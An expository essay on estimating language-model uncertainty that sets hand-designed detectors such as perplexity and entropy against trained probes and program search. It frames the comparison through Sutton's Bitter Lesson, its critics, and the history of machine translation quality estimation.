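# Hand-engineered detectors or automated search for language model uncertainty: testing the Bitter Lesson

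## How a language model's uncertainty is estimated and how estimators are scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and it writes false statements as fluently as true ones. Uncertainty estimation, which many papers call uncertainty quantification, means giving each output a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. A hospital that runs a chatbot for patients could use the number to hold back the shakiest answers, or to pass them to a nurse. The program that computes the number is a detector. (The word also covers programs that look for other properties of a text, such as an attempt at misuse.)

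People have designed most of these detectors by hand, using what they know of language models to choose the signals that seem to matter and combine them in a formula. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to design detectors instead. Their experiment bears on Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which use more computation beat human design in the long run. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing what information a detector can use and how researchers score its performance.

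### Token probabilities and three formulas

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a question and the answer so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token.

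Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the answer gives the sequence probability. For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

where $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared close to thirty methods, and the simplest of them is one minus this product.

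Long answers fare badly under a product, since every extra token multiplies it by a number that is at most one. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y \mid x)\right).$$

It equals 1 when the model gave every token of the answer a probability of 1, and it rises with uncertainty. Mean token entropy also averages over positions, but it takes in the tokens that the model could have written and did not:

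$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H_l, \qquad H_l = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<l}, x)\,\log P(v \mid y_{<l}, x),$$

with $v$ running over the whole vocabulary. The entropy $H_l$ is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

Suppose a model is asked for the date of the North Atlantic Treaty and answers "4 April 1949" in three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The sequence probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, and the perplexity is about 1.41. An answer twice as long, with the same three probabilities repeated, would have a sequence probability of 0.13 but the same perplexity. Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens the model didn't choose. If the model gave "April" a probability of 0.5 and "March" the other 0.5, the entropy at that position is 0.69 (in natural logarithms). If it spread the other 0.5 evenly over the eleven other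 months, the entropy is 1.89. The sequence probability and perplexity of the answer are the same in both cases.

All three formulas can give a low score to a model that has the date right but splits its probability between "4 April" and "April 4". That score cannot be distinguished from a low score caused by doubt about the fact. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this as a basic problem with token-level scores. Wording is only one source of variation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces differences between outputs to the question, the model's parameters, the token distributions and the decoding rule, and a single score does not show which of them is responsible.

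### Other signals

A language model computes token probabilities as it generates an answer. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that formulas using these probabilities require no extra generation, but that many companies selling access to a model do not provide them.

Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also read its internal values. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. Hidden states carry information that may never appear in the text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which small classifiers detected the type of an error, or early signs of a fabrication, from hidden states alone. Researchers have also built uncertainty formulas on the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes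 to the computation for the current one.

Other signals need only the model's output text. One method is to ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling turned on, and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers give April and three give March, the agreement score is 0.7. Counting matches works for dates and multiple-choice letters, but a detector has to group whole sentences by meaning first. Semantic entropy, probably the best-known formula of this kind, does this before measuring how spread out the answers are.

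A prompt can also ask the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. In a variant called P(True), the user shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence, which requires access to token probabilities. Lin and colleagues report that stated confidences tend to be high, round numbers. They also warn that a stated confidence is itself generated text, so it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

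### Three ways to obtain a detector

A researcher can design a formula to estimate uncertainty. Mean token entropy is one such hand-engineered detector, based on the expectation that a model is more likely to be wrong when its token probabilities are spread out. Writing the formula doesn't require a set of answers marked right or wrong, but testing it does.

A researcher can instead collect answers marked right or wrong and train a detector on them. The simplest detector multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A standard fitting procedure adjusts the weights so that the output matches the marks as closely as possible. A trained detector that takes hidden states as input is called a probe.

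A researcher can instead run a program search, in which a language model writes candidate programs, software scores each one on data, and the model uses the highest-scoring programs to write new ones.

Some estimators are partly hand-engineered and partly fitted to data. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, offer a weighted average of several hand-engineered scores, with weights that a user can tune on graded answers.

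Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit as computation grows. Training a probe is learning and program search is search, so both count as general methods in his sense, and each can be compared with hand-engineered formulas and with the other. If a searched program beat every formula but lost to a probe, the result would support Sutton's argument but count against program search. A search that scores its candidates on labeled answers has used those labels, and a formula that uses none is easier to beat. The fair comparison for the resulting program is therefore a detector trained on the same answers.

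### Scoring the order: AUROC and PRR

Most comparisons between detectors test whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Ties count as half, as in the equivalent formula for confidence scores in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

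To work out an AUROC by hand, suppose a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right answer gives six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, and the 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

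AUROC needs a clean division into right and wrong, and a translation or a summary can be partly good. Researchers can draw a line at some level of quality, but Vashurin and colleagues complain that the choice of line has been quite arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. They prefer the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also takes as its main measure. The idea is to withhold answers one after another, the most uncertain first, and to plot the average quality of those that remain. With $A$ for the area under such a curve,

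$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{detector}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

Withholding at random scores 0, and withholding in the ideal order scores 1.

For the same five answers, a right answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0. When the detector withholds zero, one, two, three and four answers, the average quality of the rest is 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, respectively. The ideal order withholds both wrong answers first, which gives 0.60, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. Random withholding gives 0.60 on average at every step. Using the mean height of each curve as its area, the PRR is about 0.75.

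PRR depends on how much of the curve it covers. Seleznyov and colleagues compute it over only the first half, for the sensible reason that hardly anyone would run a system that withholds most of its answers. In the toy example, stopping after two withheld answers lowers the same detector's score from 0.75 to 0.39. PRR figures from papers with different cut-offs are therefore not directly comparable.

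Vashurin and colleagues used PRR to show how answer length affects the performance of uncertainty estimators. They pooled question answering, translation and summarisation outputs from two models and sorted them by length. Sequence probability scored 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 on outputs of more than 210. Perplexity fell by the same amount, from 0.71 to 0.26, even though it corrects for length. One formula that measures agreement between samples fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. Some of the drop may come from the tasks, since many of the short outputs answer multiple-choice questions and many of the long ones answer arithmetic problems. Length can also make a detector look better than it is. As Lin and colleagues note, where long answers are wrong more often, any score that grows with length will appear to predict errors.

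### Calibration

A detector is calibrated when its confidence matches how often the answers are right. Among answers to which it assigns a 20 per cent chance of error, about one in five should be wrong. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores.

If the scores for the five earlier answers are treated as chances of error, they average 0.44, close to the actual error rate of 0.40 (two answers in five). Dividing every score by ten keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the average stated chance of error falls to 0.044, far below the actual rate. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated chance and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none), worsens from 0.14 to 0.35.

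Some detectors rank answers well but are poorly calibrated. Ou and colleagues tested a range of methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with trivia questions. P(True) had the highest AUROC, 0.86, but its expected calibration error was 53 percentage points. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Sequence probability ranked the answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.85, and had a much lower calibration error of 22 points.

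If 40 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, a detector that gives every answer a 0.4 probability of being wrong is perfectly calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of one right and one wrong answer is a tie.

Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. Vashurin and colleagues use a separate set of graded answers to fit a curve from raw score to expected quality. The curve can only run in one direction, so it preserves the order of the answers and can't fix a detector that ranks them wrongly. That is a fair reason for comparisons to concentrate on AUROC and PRR, though a patient shown a "4 per cent chance of error" still needs that number to be accurate.

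### What winning could mean

The obvious goal is accuracy on familiar data, meaning questions of the kind the designers used to build or choose the detector, but a detector that achieves this may still be inaccurate on new data. Even formulas with nothing to fit can perform much worse on a new model or task. In tests by Ou and colleagues on one trivia benchmark, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 on Qwen3-4B but only 0.52 on Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model. Sequence probability on Qwen3-4B fell from 0.85 on trivia to 0.48 on programming problems, which is no better than guessing. Trained and searched detectors run a further risk out of distribution, that is, on data from a different source or of a different kind, because their makers selected them for success on one set of answers, and some of that success may depend on quirks of that set. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the ranking of their scorers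 changed considerably between datasets, and they recommend tuning for each use. This is good advice for someone who has marked answers from their own users, but it gives little help when the users' questions can't be predicted.

Estimators are also judged by how much computation they need per query. Lin and colleagues estimate that token probabilities, probes and stated confidence take roughly as much computation as the answer itself, while a method that draws ten samples takes about ten times as much. Sampling is especially demanding with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much extra samples help on mathematics tasks. Stated confidence from a single run had an average AUROC of 0.71, and averaging it over eight runs raised that to 0.81.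 Combining stated confidence with agreement between runs, in an equal mix that the researchers set by hand, reached 0.84 with only two runs, a quarter of the computation. The resources used to build a detector should be counted separately, because training and search happen once, while estimation is repeated for every query.

Finally, a detector might be preferable because people can understand it. Anyone can check what perplexity does, but a probe may have thousands of weights that mean little individually. Seleznyov and colleagues present program search as a way to get both automation and readability, because it produces ordinary Python code. How understandable the detector is still depends on that code, since a person can follow every line of a long program and be unable to explain why it flagged one answer and passed another.

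## Sutton's bitter lesson: the claim, its evidence and the objections

The choice between writing a detector's code by hand and searching for it is a recent case of a much older dispute in AI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error), took a side in his short essay "The Bitter Lesson", dated 13 March 2019. He concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

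### The claim

Sutton bases his claim on the cost per unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge of a problem would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and Sutton thinks that using it is all that matters in the long run.

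Falling computing costs alone don't support Sutton's conclusion. Suppose the cost of computation halves every two years, and an expert's rule makes a program as good as one with four times the computation. After four years, a program without the rule can match the first program's original performance for the same money. But the program with the rule can use the cheaper computation too, and if it gains just as much, it keeps its lead. Sutton's argument also requires built-in knowledge to reduce how much a program gains from more computation.

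Sutton argues that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method, which makes it harder to scale up. Researchers also have to divide their time between using knowledge and using computation, and they become committed to the approach they have invested in. He concedes that the two "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to". He is describing a pattern he sees in the history of AI, so a particular field could be an exception.

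He describes the pattern in four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He calls the lesson bitter because this approach succeeds over the one researchers preferred.

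Sutton ends by arguing that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries and build in only the methods that can find such things. He wants AI agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have ...". For uncertainty estimation, this means building a procedure that finds the signs of a wrong answer, rather than building in the signs people already know.

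### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply through possible moves on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that drew on human understanding of the game. They objected that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. Computer Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, and in Sutton's view all that effort proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched on a large scale. The Go programs also learned to estimate how good a position was by playing against themselves.

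Sutton's speech recognition example starts with a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to hidden Markov models, statistical models that treat speech as a chain of unobserved states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. Deep learning later used even more data and computation, and less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges or computed SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced both.

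Deep Blue fits the pattern less neatly than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and computing, points out that it examined about 200 million positions per second but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For example, Deep Blue gave a rook behind a pawn that might capture an enemy pawn about half the value of an unobstructed rook, and this rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Experts derived many of the features from games that the machine's predecessors lost.

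Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid. The later program AlphaZero is a better example for Sutton, since it had no hand-engineered features and learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. But Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. He complains that "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean that the general method wins in five years or in a hundred. So a researcher who needs a working detector next year can agree with Sutton and still design it by hand.

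### What the argument takes for granted

Sutton explicitly assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper and that some methods keep improving as they use more of it. He also assumes, without saying so, that a computer can score success quickly and often. Search methods need these scores to compare candidates, and learning methods need them to measure errors. If every comparison took an hour of an expert's time, cheaper processors would hardly speed up the search.

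Go meets this condition almost perfectly. A finished game has a winner under fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times without human supervision. But the result comes only at the end, so the program needs a way to judge earlier moves. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton explained that the program can learn to predict the final outcome from the current position. If capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, that increase serves as an immediate reward for the capture. Deep Blue also needed to judge unfinished games, but people had written most of its criteria.

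In speech and vision, a program's output is right if it matches a transcript or label that a person wrote. Software can reuse those labels any number of times, and each further comparison takes almost no computation, but it cannot produce new labels the way a Go program produces new games. Uncertainty estimation is closer to speech and vision than to Go. Once people or software have marked a set of answers right or wrong, a computer can quickly calculate the AUROC of thousands of candidate detectors.

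Sutton's choice of examples may also partly explain the pattern he found. Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson for AI research?* (2019) summarises a reply by Katherine Bailey, who argued that using well-defined problems as the measure of AI naturally favours search and learning. Nielsen adds cases from outside Sutton's list. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator, and better algorithms based on human understanding have advanced the factoring of large whole numbers far more than faster computers have. To the objection that these are not AI problems, he replies that excluding them would define AI as whatever people find hard to program by hand. That seems right to me as a criticism of the claim's scope, though it does not refute Sutton's four examples.

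### Clune's version of the argument

In May 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune made a similar argument in *AI-GAs* and cited Sutton in support. Clune describes three stages that recur in machine learning. Researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they design some components and let a learning algorithm work out how to combine them. Finally, with enough data and computation, they let the algorithm learn everything. In computer vision, for example, second-stage systems learned to combine hand-designed features such as SIFT, and from about 2012 neural networks learned the features as well.

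We can sort detectors in the same way. Perplexity belongs to the first stage, a fitted weighted average of designed scores belongs to the second, and a probe that reads raw hidden states belongs to the third.

Clune expects the trend to extend to the design of machine learning systems themselves. By 2019, automated searches had already found neural network designs that beat human ones on CIFAR and ImageNet, two standard image recognition tests that researchers had spent years optimising for. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn the network's design, the learning algorithm and the training environments. He cites biological evolution as proof that this can work, because a simple process produced human intelligence, although it needed an unfathomable amount of computation. Clune is more cautious than Sutton about timing, as he thinks hand-built systems will probably perform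 better in the near to middle term and is highly uncertain which path will reach general AI first.

He also points out that search can fail even when scoring takes little compute, because the score can be flat or deceptive. A flat score gives no direction. Selecting bacteria by their IQ test results would never lead to intelligence, because every bacterium scores zero. With a deceptive score, each small improvement leads towards a dead end. Answer length could mislead a search for detectors in this way, so that it keeps refining programs that mostly count tokens.

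### Brooks on where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). His main objection is that general methods move human design elsewhere rather than removing it. People still have to choose the network's architecture and training regime and assemble the training data, and the labels carry human knowledge into the system.

Brooks illustrates this with a self-driving car network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can perceive that colour under different kinds of light. An engineer could build this ability, called colour constancy, into the network. Sutton's followers would prefer to train on more images. Brooks answers that preparing those images and labels builds in just as much knowledge, and that claiming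 otherwise is "sleight of hand".

Clune's paper supports Brooks up to a point. Clune notes that when researchers let a program learn its own learning algorithm, their work shifts to designing the environments in which it learns. He proposes automating that as well. Whether this helps depends on how much work is left and how often people have to repeat it. One set of labels can serve thousands of candidate detectors, but people have to think through each new hand-engineered formula. Brooks shows that people still have work to do, but not that they have as much as before.

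He also wants to count the total cost, including electricity. A self-driving car in 2019 used about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain, and some computer architects said the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Nielsen agrees that progress in chips is slowing, but guesses that computation per unit of cost could still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through specialised hardware and chips built in three dimensions. For detectors, electricity costs matter mainly during use, since a hospital would pay for each estimate.

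### Convolution, symmetry and the right kind of built-in knowledge

Brooks's best example of hidden design is convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about eyes in one corner also works in another. Its designers built in their knowledge that objects can appear anywhere. Brooks thinks a network would need many times more computation to learn this itself. Sutton himself mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks still use, so his claim is that the successful vision methods had less built-in knowledge, not none.

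Later work removed even convolution. Lydia Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, cites the Vision Transformer of 2020, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. It achieved the best results of its time after training on more than 300 million images. This supports Sutton's long-run claim, but it also shows that doing without built-in knowledge can take more data. Such knowledge is therefore most useful to people who have little data.

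The physicist Kyle Cranmer, whom Nielsen quotes, says that some problems in lattice field theory (the simulation of quantum fields on a grid) are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. Learning without them seems to take much more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more. Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested in reply to Cranmer that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

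An example from language, by contrast, supports Sutton's claim. Felix Hill notes in *The Bittersweet Lesson* (2024) that words which depend on each other usually stand close together. Across many languages, the most common distance is one word, and the median is one or two. Recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time, have a built-in bias toward such short distances. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, lack this bias and consistently do better. Hill argues that a general network learns the common pattern easily because it is so common, while the built-in bias makes rare long-distance links harder to learn.

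Hill thinks designers still have work to do. Self-attention, which lets each word in a Transformer draw on the others, is a design choice, and he values it because it scales well and works like a search over possible meanings. He recommends building in what improves scale, learning or search, and leaving out what only describes the data.

Cranmer's and Hill's cases are compatible. A physical symmetry holds without exception, so building it in excludes only wrong solutions. Related words tend to be close together, but not always, so building that in also makes some right solutions harder to reach. Most uncertainty formulas also rely on tendencies. Widely spread token probabilities (high entropy) often accompany a wrong answer, but sometimes they reflect only a choice of wording, and a model can also be confident in a false answer. By Hill's reasoning, a trained detector should learn the usual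 link between entropy and error by itself and improve on the formulas in the exceptions. The principle that two wordings of the same date deserve the same score is closer to a symmetry, so a designer has better reason to build it in.

### Data as a separate limit

Sutton weighs human knowledge against computation and says little about data. Floris den Hengst (2019) records that Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, responded to Sutton in April 2019. A TWIML interview with Welling, *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*, covers the relative importance of models, data and compute. Data is worth considering separately because its cost need not fall when the cost of computation does. Den Hengst adds that practical, domain-specific work brought AI many of its datasets and much of its funding. If so, the approach that Sutton regards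 as a detour helped fund the methods that replaced it.

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, makes the objection most directly. In chess and Go, a program can generate as much data as it needs, choose which situations to learn from, and rely on every result equally. But people have to write text, and its quality depends on their reasons for writing it. Using text from a language model doesn't remove this dependence on people, because the model learned from human text. Rogers concludes that scaling has made language models more reliant on human knowledge. She accepts that Sutton was writing about the knowledge of the researchers who build a system. The loophole in her title is the knowledge that enters through the training data.

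Her objection applies with some force to detectors. A language model can produce a million new answers overnight, but a person or a program must still check which ones are true. A program can check arithmetic, but checking an answer about a rare drug interaction may require a pharmacist.

### Sutton on language models

Patel asked Sutton in 2025 whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since many people had used the essay to justify scaling them up. Sutton answered that they use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost to one that scaled better. Patel suggested that such systems could start from a language model. Sutton replied that in every past case people could have started with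 human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but that in practice this had always turned out badly.

Andrew Trask objects in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, and that learning everything from scratch would amount to running evolution again. The dispute matters for program search because the language model that writes the candidate programs was trained on published work on uncertainty, so the search starts from human knowledge even if nobody types in a formula.

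Sutton's deeper complaint is that language models lack a goal. Without one, he says, there is no right thing to say and nothing to check a belief against. Patel countered that predicting the next token is a goal, but Sutton rejected this because the prediction does not change the world. He made an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (The Decoder, 2026) reports his related view that ordinary generative AI cannot evaluate its own results. Program search avoids this problem by having separate software evaluate the results.

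Sutton made two other remarks in the interview that limit how far the essay's argument applies. He said that nothing in gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, makes a network generalise well to new situations. When networks do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers tried different things until they found a representation that worked. A trained detector could therefore outperform a hand-engineered one on familiar questions and still need human judgement to work on unfamiliar ones. Sutton also described the bitter lesson as an empirical observation about seventy years of history, which "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

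### The prediction for detectors

The essay implies a prediction about trends. If the designers of formulas and the builders of general methods have the same signals from the language model and the same marked answers, and test their detectors on the same new answers, the hand-engineered formulas should do well at first and then level off. The trained or searched detectors should keep improving as their builders use more computation, and should eventually overtake the formulas by a wide margin. Designed components should also become less useful to a learned detector as it grows.

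Suppose the best hand-engineered formula has a PRR of 0.45. A search that tries 100 programs might find one that scores 0.40, and a search that tries 10,000 might find one that scores 0.50. The score of 0.40 alone would not count against Sutton, because he expects human knowledge to win in the short term. If we had only the score of 0.50, it would be weak evidence for him, because it would not show whether trying more programs improves the result. The same caution applies to the 2026 experiment by Seleznyov and colleagues, who cite Sutton as part of their argument for using search.

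Several findings would count against the prediction. The clearest would be a search or training run that stopped improving before it matched the best formula, even with a hundred times more computation. Another would be that adding designed scores to a learned detector helped equally at every scale, because human knowledge would then be adding to the gains from computation rather than obstructing them. If accuracy rose with the number of labelled answers but hardly at all with computation, the limit would be human labelling, as Rogers's argument suggests. And if learned detectors did better than the formulas on familiar data but worse on new kinds of questions, and more computation did not close the gap, the formulas would remain the better choice for those questions.

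## Machine translation quality estimation: an earlier contest between designed features and learning

Machine translation researchers have already been through much of this contest between designed and learned methods. Since the early 2010s they have built programs that predict how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with, a task they call quality estimation. A translation agency could use these predictions much as a hospital might use uncertainty scores, publishing the translations predicted to be best and sending the rest to an editor. Quality is a matter of degree, though, so a translation can be clumsy without being wrong. Teams have tested their programs on shared data at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, since 2012, so we can follow both kinds of method over many years.

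### Seventeen designed features

The organisers gave the first participants data, evaluation measures and a set of baseline features, according to WMT's *Shared Task* (2013). A feature here is a number that researchers expect to be related to translation quality. The standard baseline had 17 features, including the numbers of words and punctuation marks in the source sentence and in the translation, the probability of each text under a simple language model, the share of source words that were rare in a large corpus, and the average number of possible translations per source word.

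Suppose a system translates "The judge dropped the charges." A translation of fifteen words would look suspicious, because the source has five. The language model would give a clumsy translation a low probability. The word "charges" can mean accusations, fees or amounts of electricity, so it would raise the average number of possible translations per word, a sign that the sentence is hard to translate. None of these numbers directly measures whether the system chose the right meaning. A fluent translation in which the judge dropped the fees could look fine on most of them.

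*QuEst* (Specia, Shah and colleagues, 2013) released an open-source toolkit that computed such features and became the source of the official WMT baseline. The toolkit also drew on topic models and on parsers, which analyse a sentence's grammar. In a companion paper on its design, Shah, Avramidis and colleagues (2013) noted that word counts and language model scores were easy to extract but that more advanced features could be "very labour-intensive". Sutton complains about this demand on researchers' time.

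Even in this period, people designed only the features. A standard algorithm learned to predict quality from them, using translations people had already rated or corrected. This is the second of Clune's three stages. Both sides of the later contest therefore depended on human labels but differed over whether people or networks should design the features.

### Networks that learned their own features

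The predictor-estimator, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, had two parts. The predictor was a neural network trained on large amounts of translated text to predict the words of a translation. The estimator was a second network that learned to turn the predictor's internal vectors into a quality score. Only the estimator needed rated translations. A probe on a language model's hidden states has a similar structure, with a large network trained on plentiful text and a smaller part trained on scarce labels.

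By 2020 networks of this kind had overtaken designed features. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, described them as the best performers of the time but said they needed a lot of computation and labelled data from the right domain. In the same year TransQuest replaced the purpose-built predictor with XLM-RoBERTa, a general network already trained on text in about 100 languages, and fine-tuned it on rated translations. CometKiwi took a very similar approach and was among the best reference-free systems at WMT in 2022.

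These programs needed a lot of ratings. CometKiwi was trained on human scores from the WMT evaluations of 2017 to 2019 and a separate corpus of rated translations. MetricX-25, a larger program from 2025, was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023.

Languages with few speakers rarely have large collections of human ratings. *ChrEnTranslate* (2021) describes a Cherokee–English translator whose developers could not collect thousands of ratings, so they trained their estimator to predict BLEU, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference translation. They accepted that trained estimators generally worked better, but suspected that this advantage would not carry over to open-ended text without a large set of human ratings, so they also tried methods that needed no training.

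GEMBA, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, dropped the training step. It prompts a general-purpose language model to score the quality of a translation, given the source text.

### Scores from the translator's own probabilities

Fomicheva and colleagues had already shown another way to avoid training. Most estimators used only the translation system's input and output, but theirs used information from inside the system, on the assumption that a more confident system translates better. Researchers had used sequence probability with older statistical systems, but neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the team designed a family of scores.

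Two of these were the length-normalised log-probability, which carries the same information as perplexity, and mean token entropy. A third measured how much the token probabilities varied, which their average does not show. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but only the first pair includes a word to which the system assigned a low probability.

Other scores used dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units, so that each run uses a slightly different network. The researchers computed the mean and variance of the log-probability over several runs. They also had each altered network produce its own translation and measured how similar the wordings were, reasoning that a confident system would produce nearly the same translation each time. Agreement scores for language models work the same way, but their variation usually comes from random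 sampling.

The last group of scores used entropy to measure how widely the system spread its attention over the source words. A Transformer computes many sets of attention weights, and the researchers had no clear reason to prefer any of them, so they tried both the minimum entropy and the average. Hand-engineering often involves choices like this, and an automated search could test many more options.

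The best of these scores correlated with human ratings about as well as strong trained estimators did, if the translation model's probabilities were well calibrated. Earlier untrained methods had done much worse than trained ones. Several of the scores later became standard baselines for language models. The benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, for example, includes perplexity, mean token entropy and the similarity of wording between samples.

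Fomicheva and colleagues' scores needed no human ratings to compute, but testing them did require ratings. Existing datasets with direct human ratings had only a few hundred translations per language pair, so the team had people rate 10,000 for each of six pairs. An extended version of their dataset became the separate corpus used to train CometKiwi, a competitor to the label-free scores.

### The 2025 and 2026 evaluations

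*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 programs on 16 language pairs. Its baselines no longer included the 17-feature system. The closest thing to a hand-engineered competitor was chrF, a 2015 formula that counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Someone must supply that reference, which gives chrF a good answer to compare against, an advantage no uncertainty estimator has in use.

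The table gives results for 2025 and for 2026, when the evaluation covered eight priority language pairs. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints the official 2026 scores. The "systems" columns show how well a program's comparisons of whole translation systems match human ones. The "passages" columns show the same for different translations of a single passage. Higher scores are better in every column, but WMT changed the passage measure between the two years, so only comparisons within a column are reliable.

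| Program | Method | Uses a reference | 2025 systems | 2025 passages | 2026 systems | 2026 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | prompted | no | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompted | no | 0.811 | 0.533 | – | – |
| chrF | designed formula | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | trained on ratings | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
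| CometKiwi22 | trained on ratings | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| UvA-MT | token likelihood | no | 0.466 | 0.464 | – | – |

In 2025, prompted language models were best at comparing systems, but chrF and two other reference-based formulas led on individual passages. This surprised the organisers, who could not fully explain it. In 2026, the strongest prompted models led on both measures, and Gemini 3.6 Flash was the top official entry. The trained programs in the table date from 2022, so their poor results are evidence against those particular models more than against training in general. Yet even MetricX-25, which had a newer network and was trained on nine years of ratings, scored only 0.711 on systems and 0.530 on passages in 2025.

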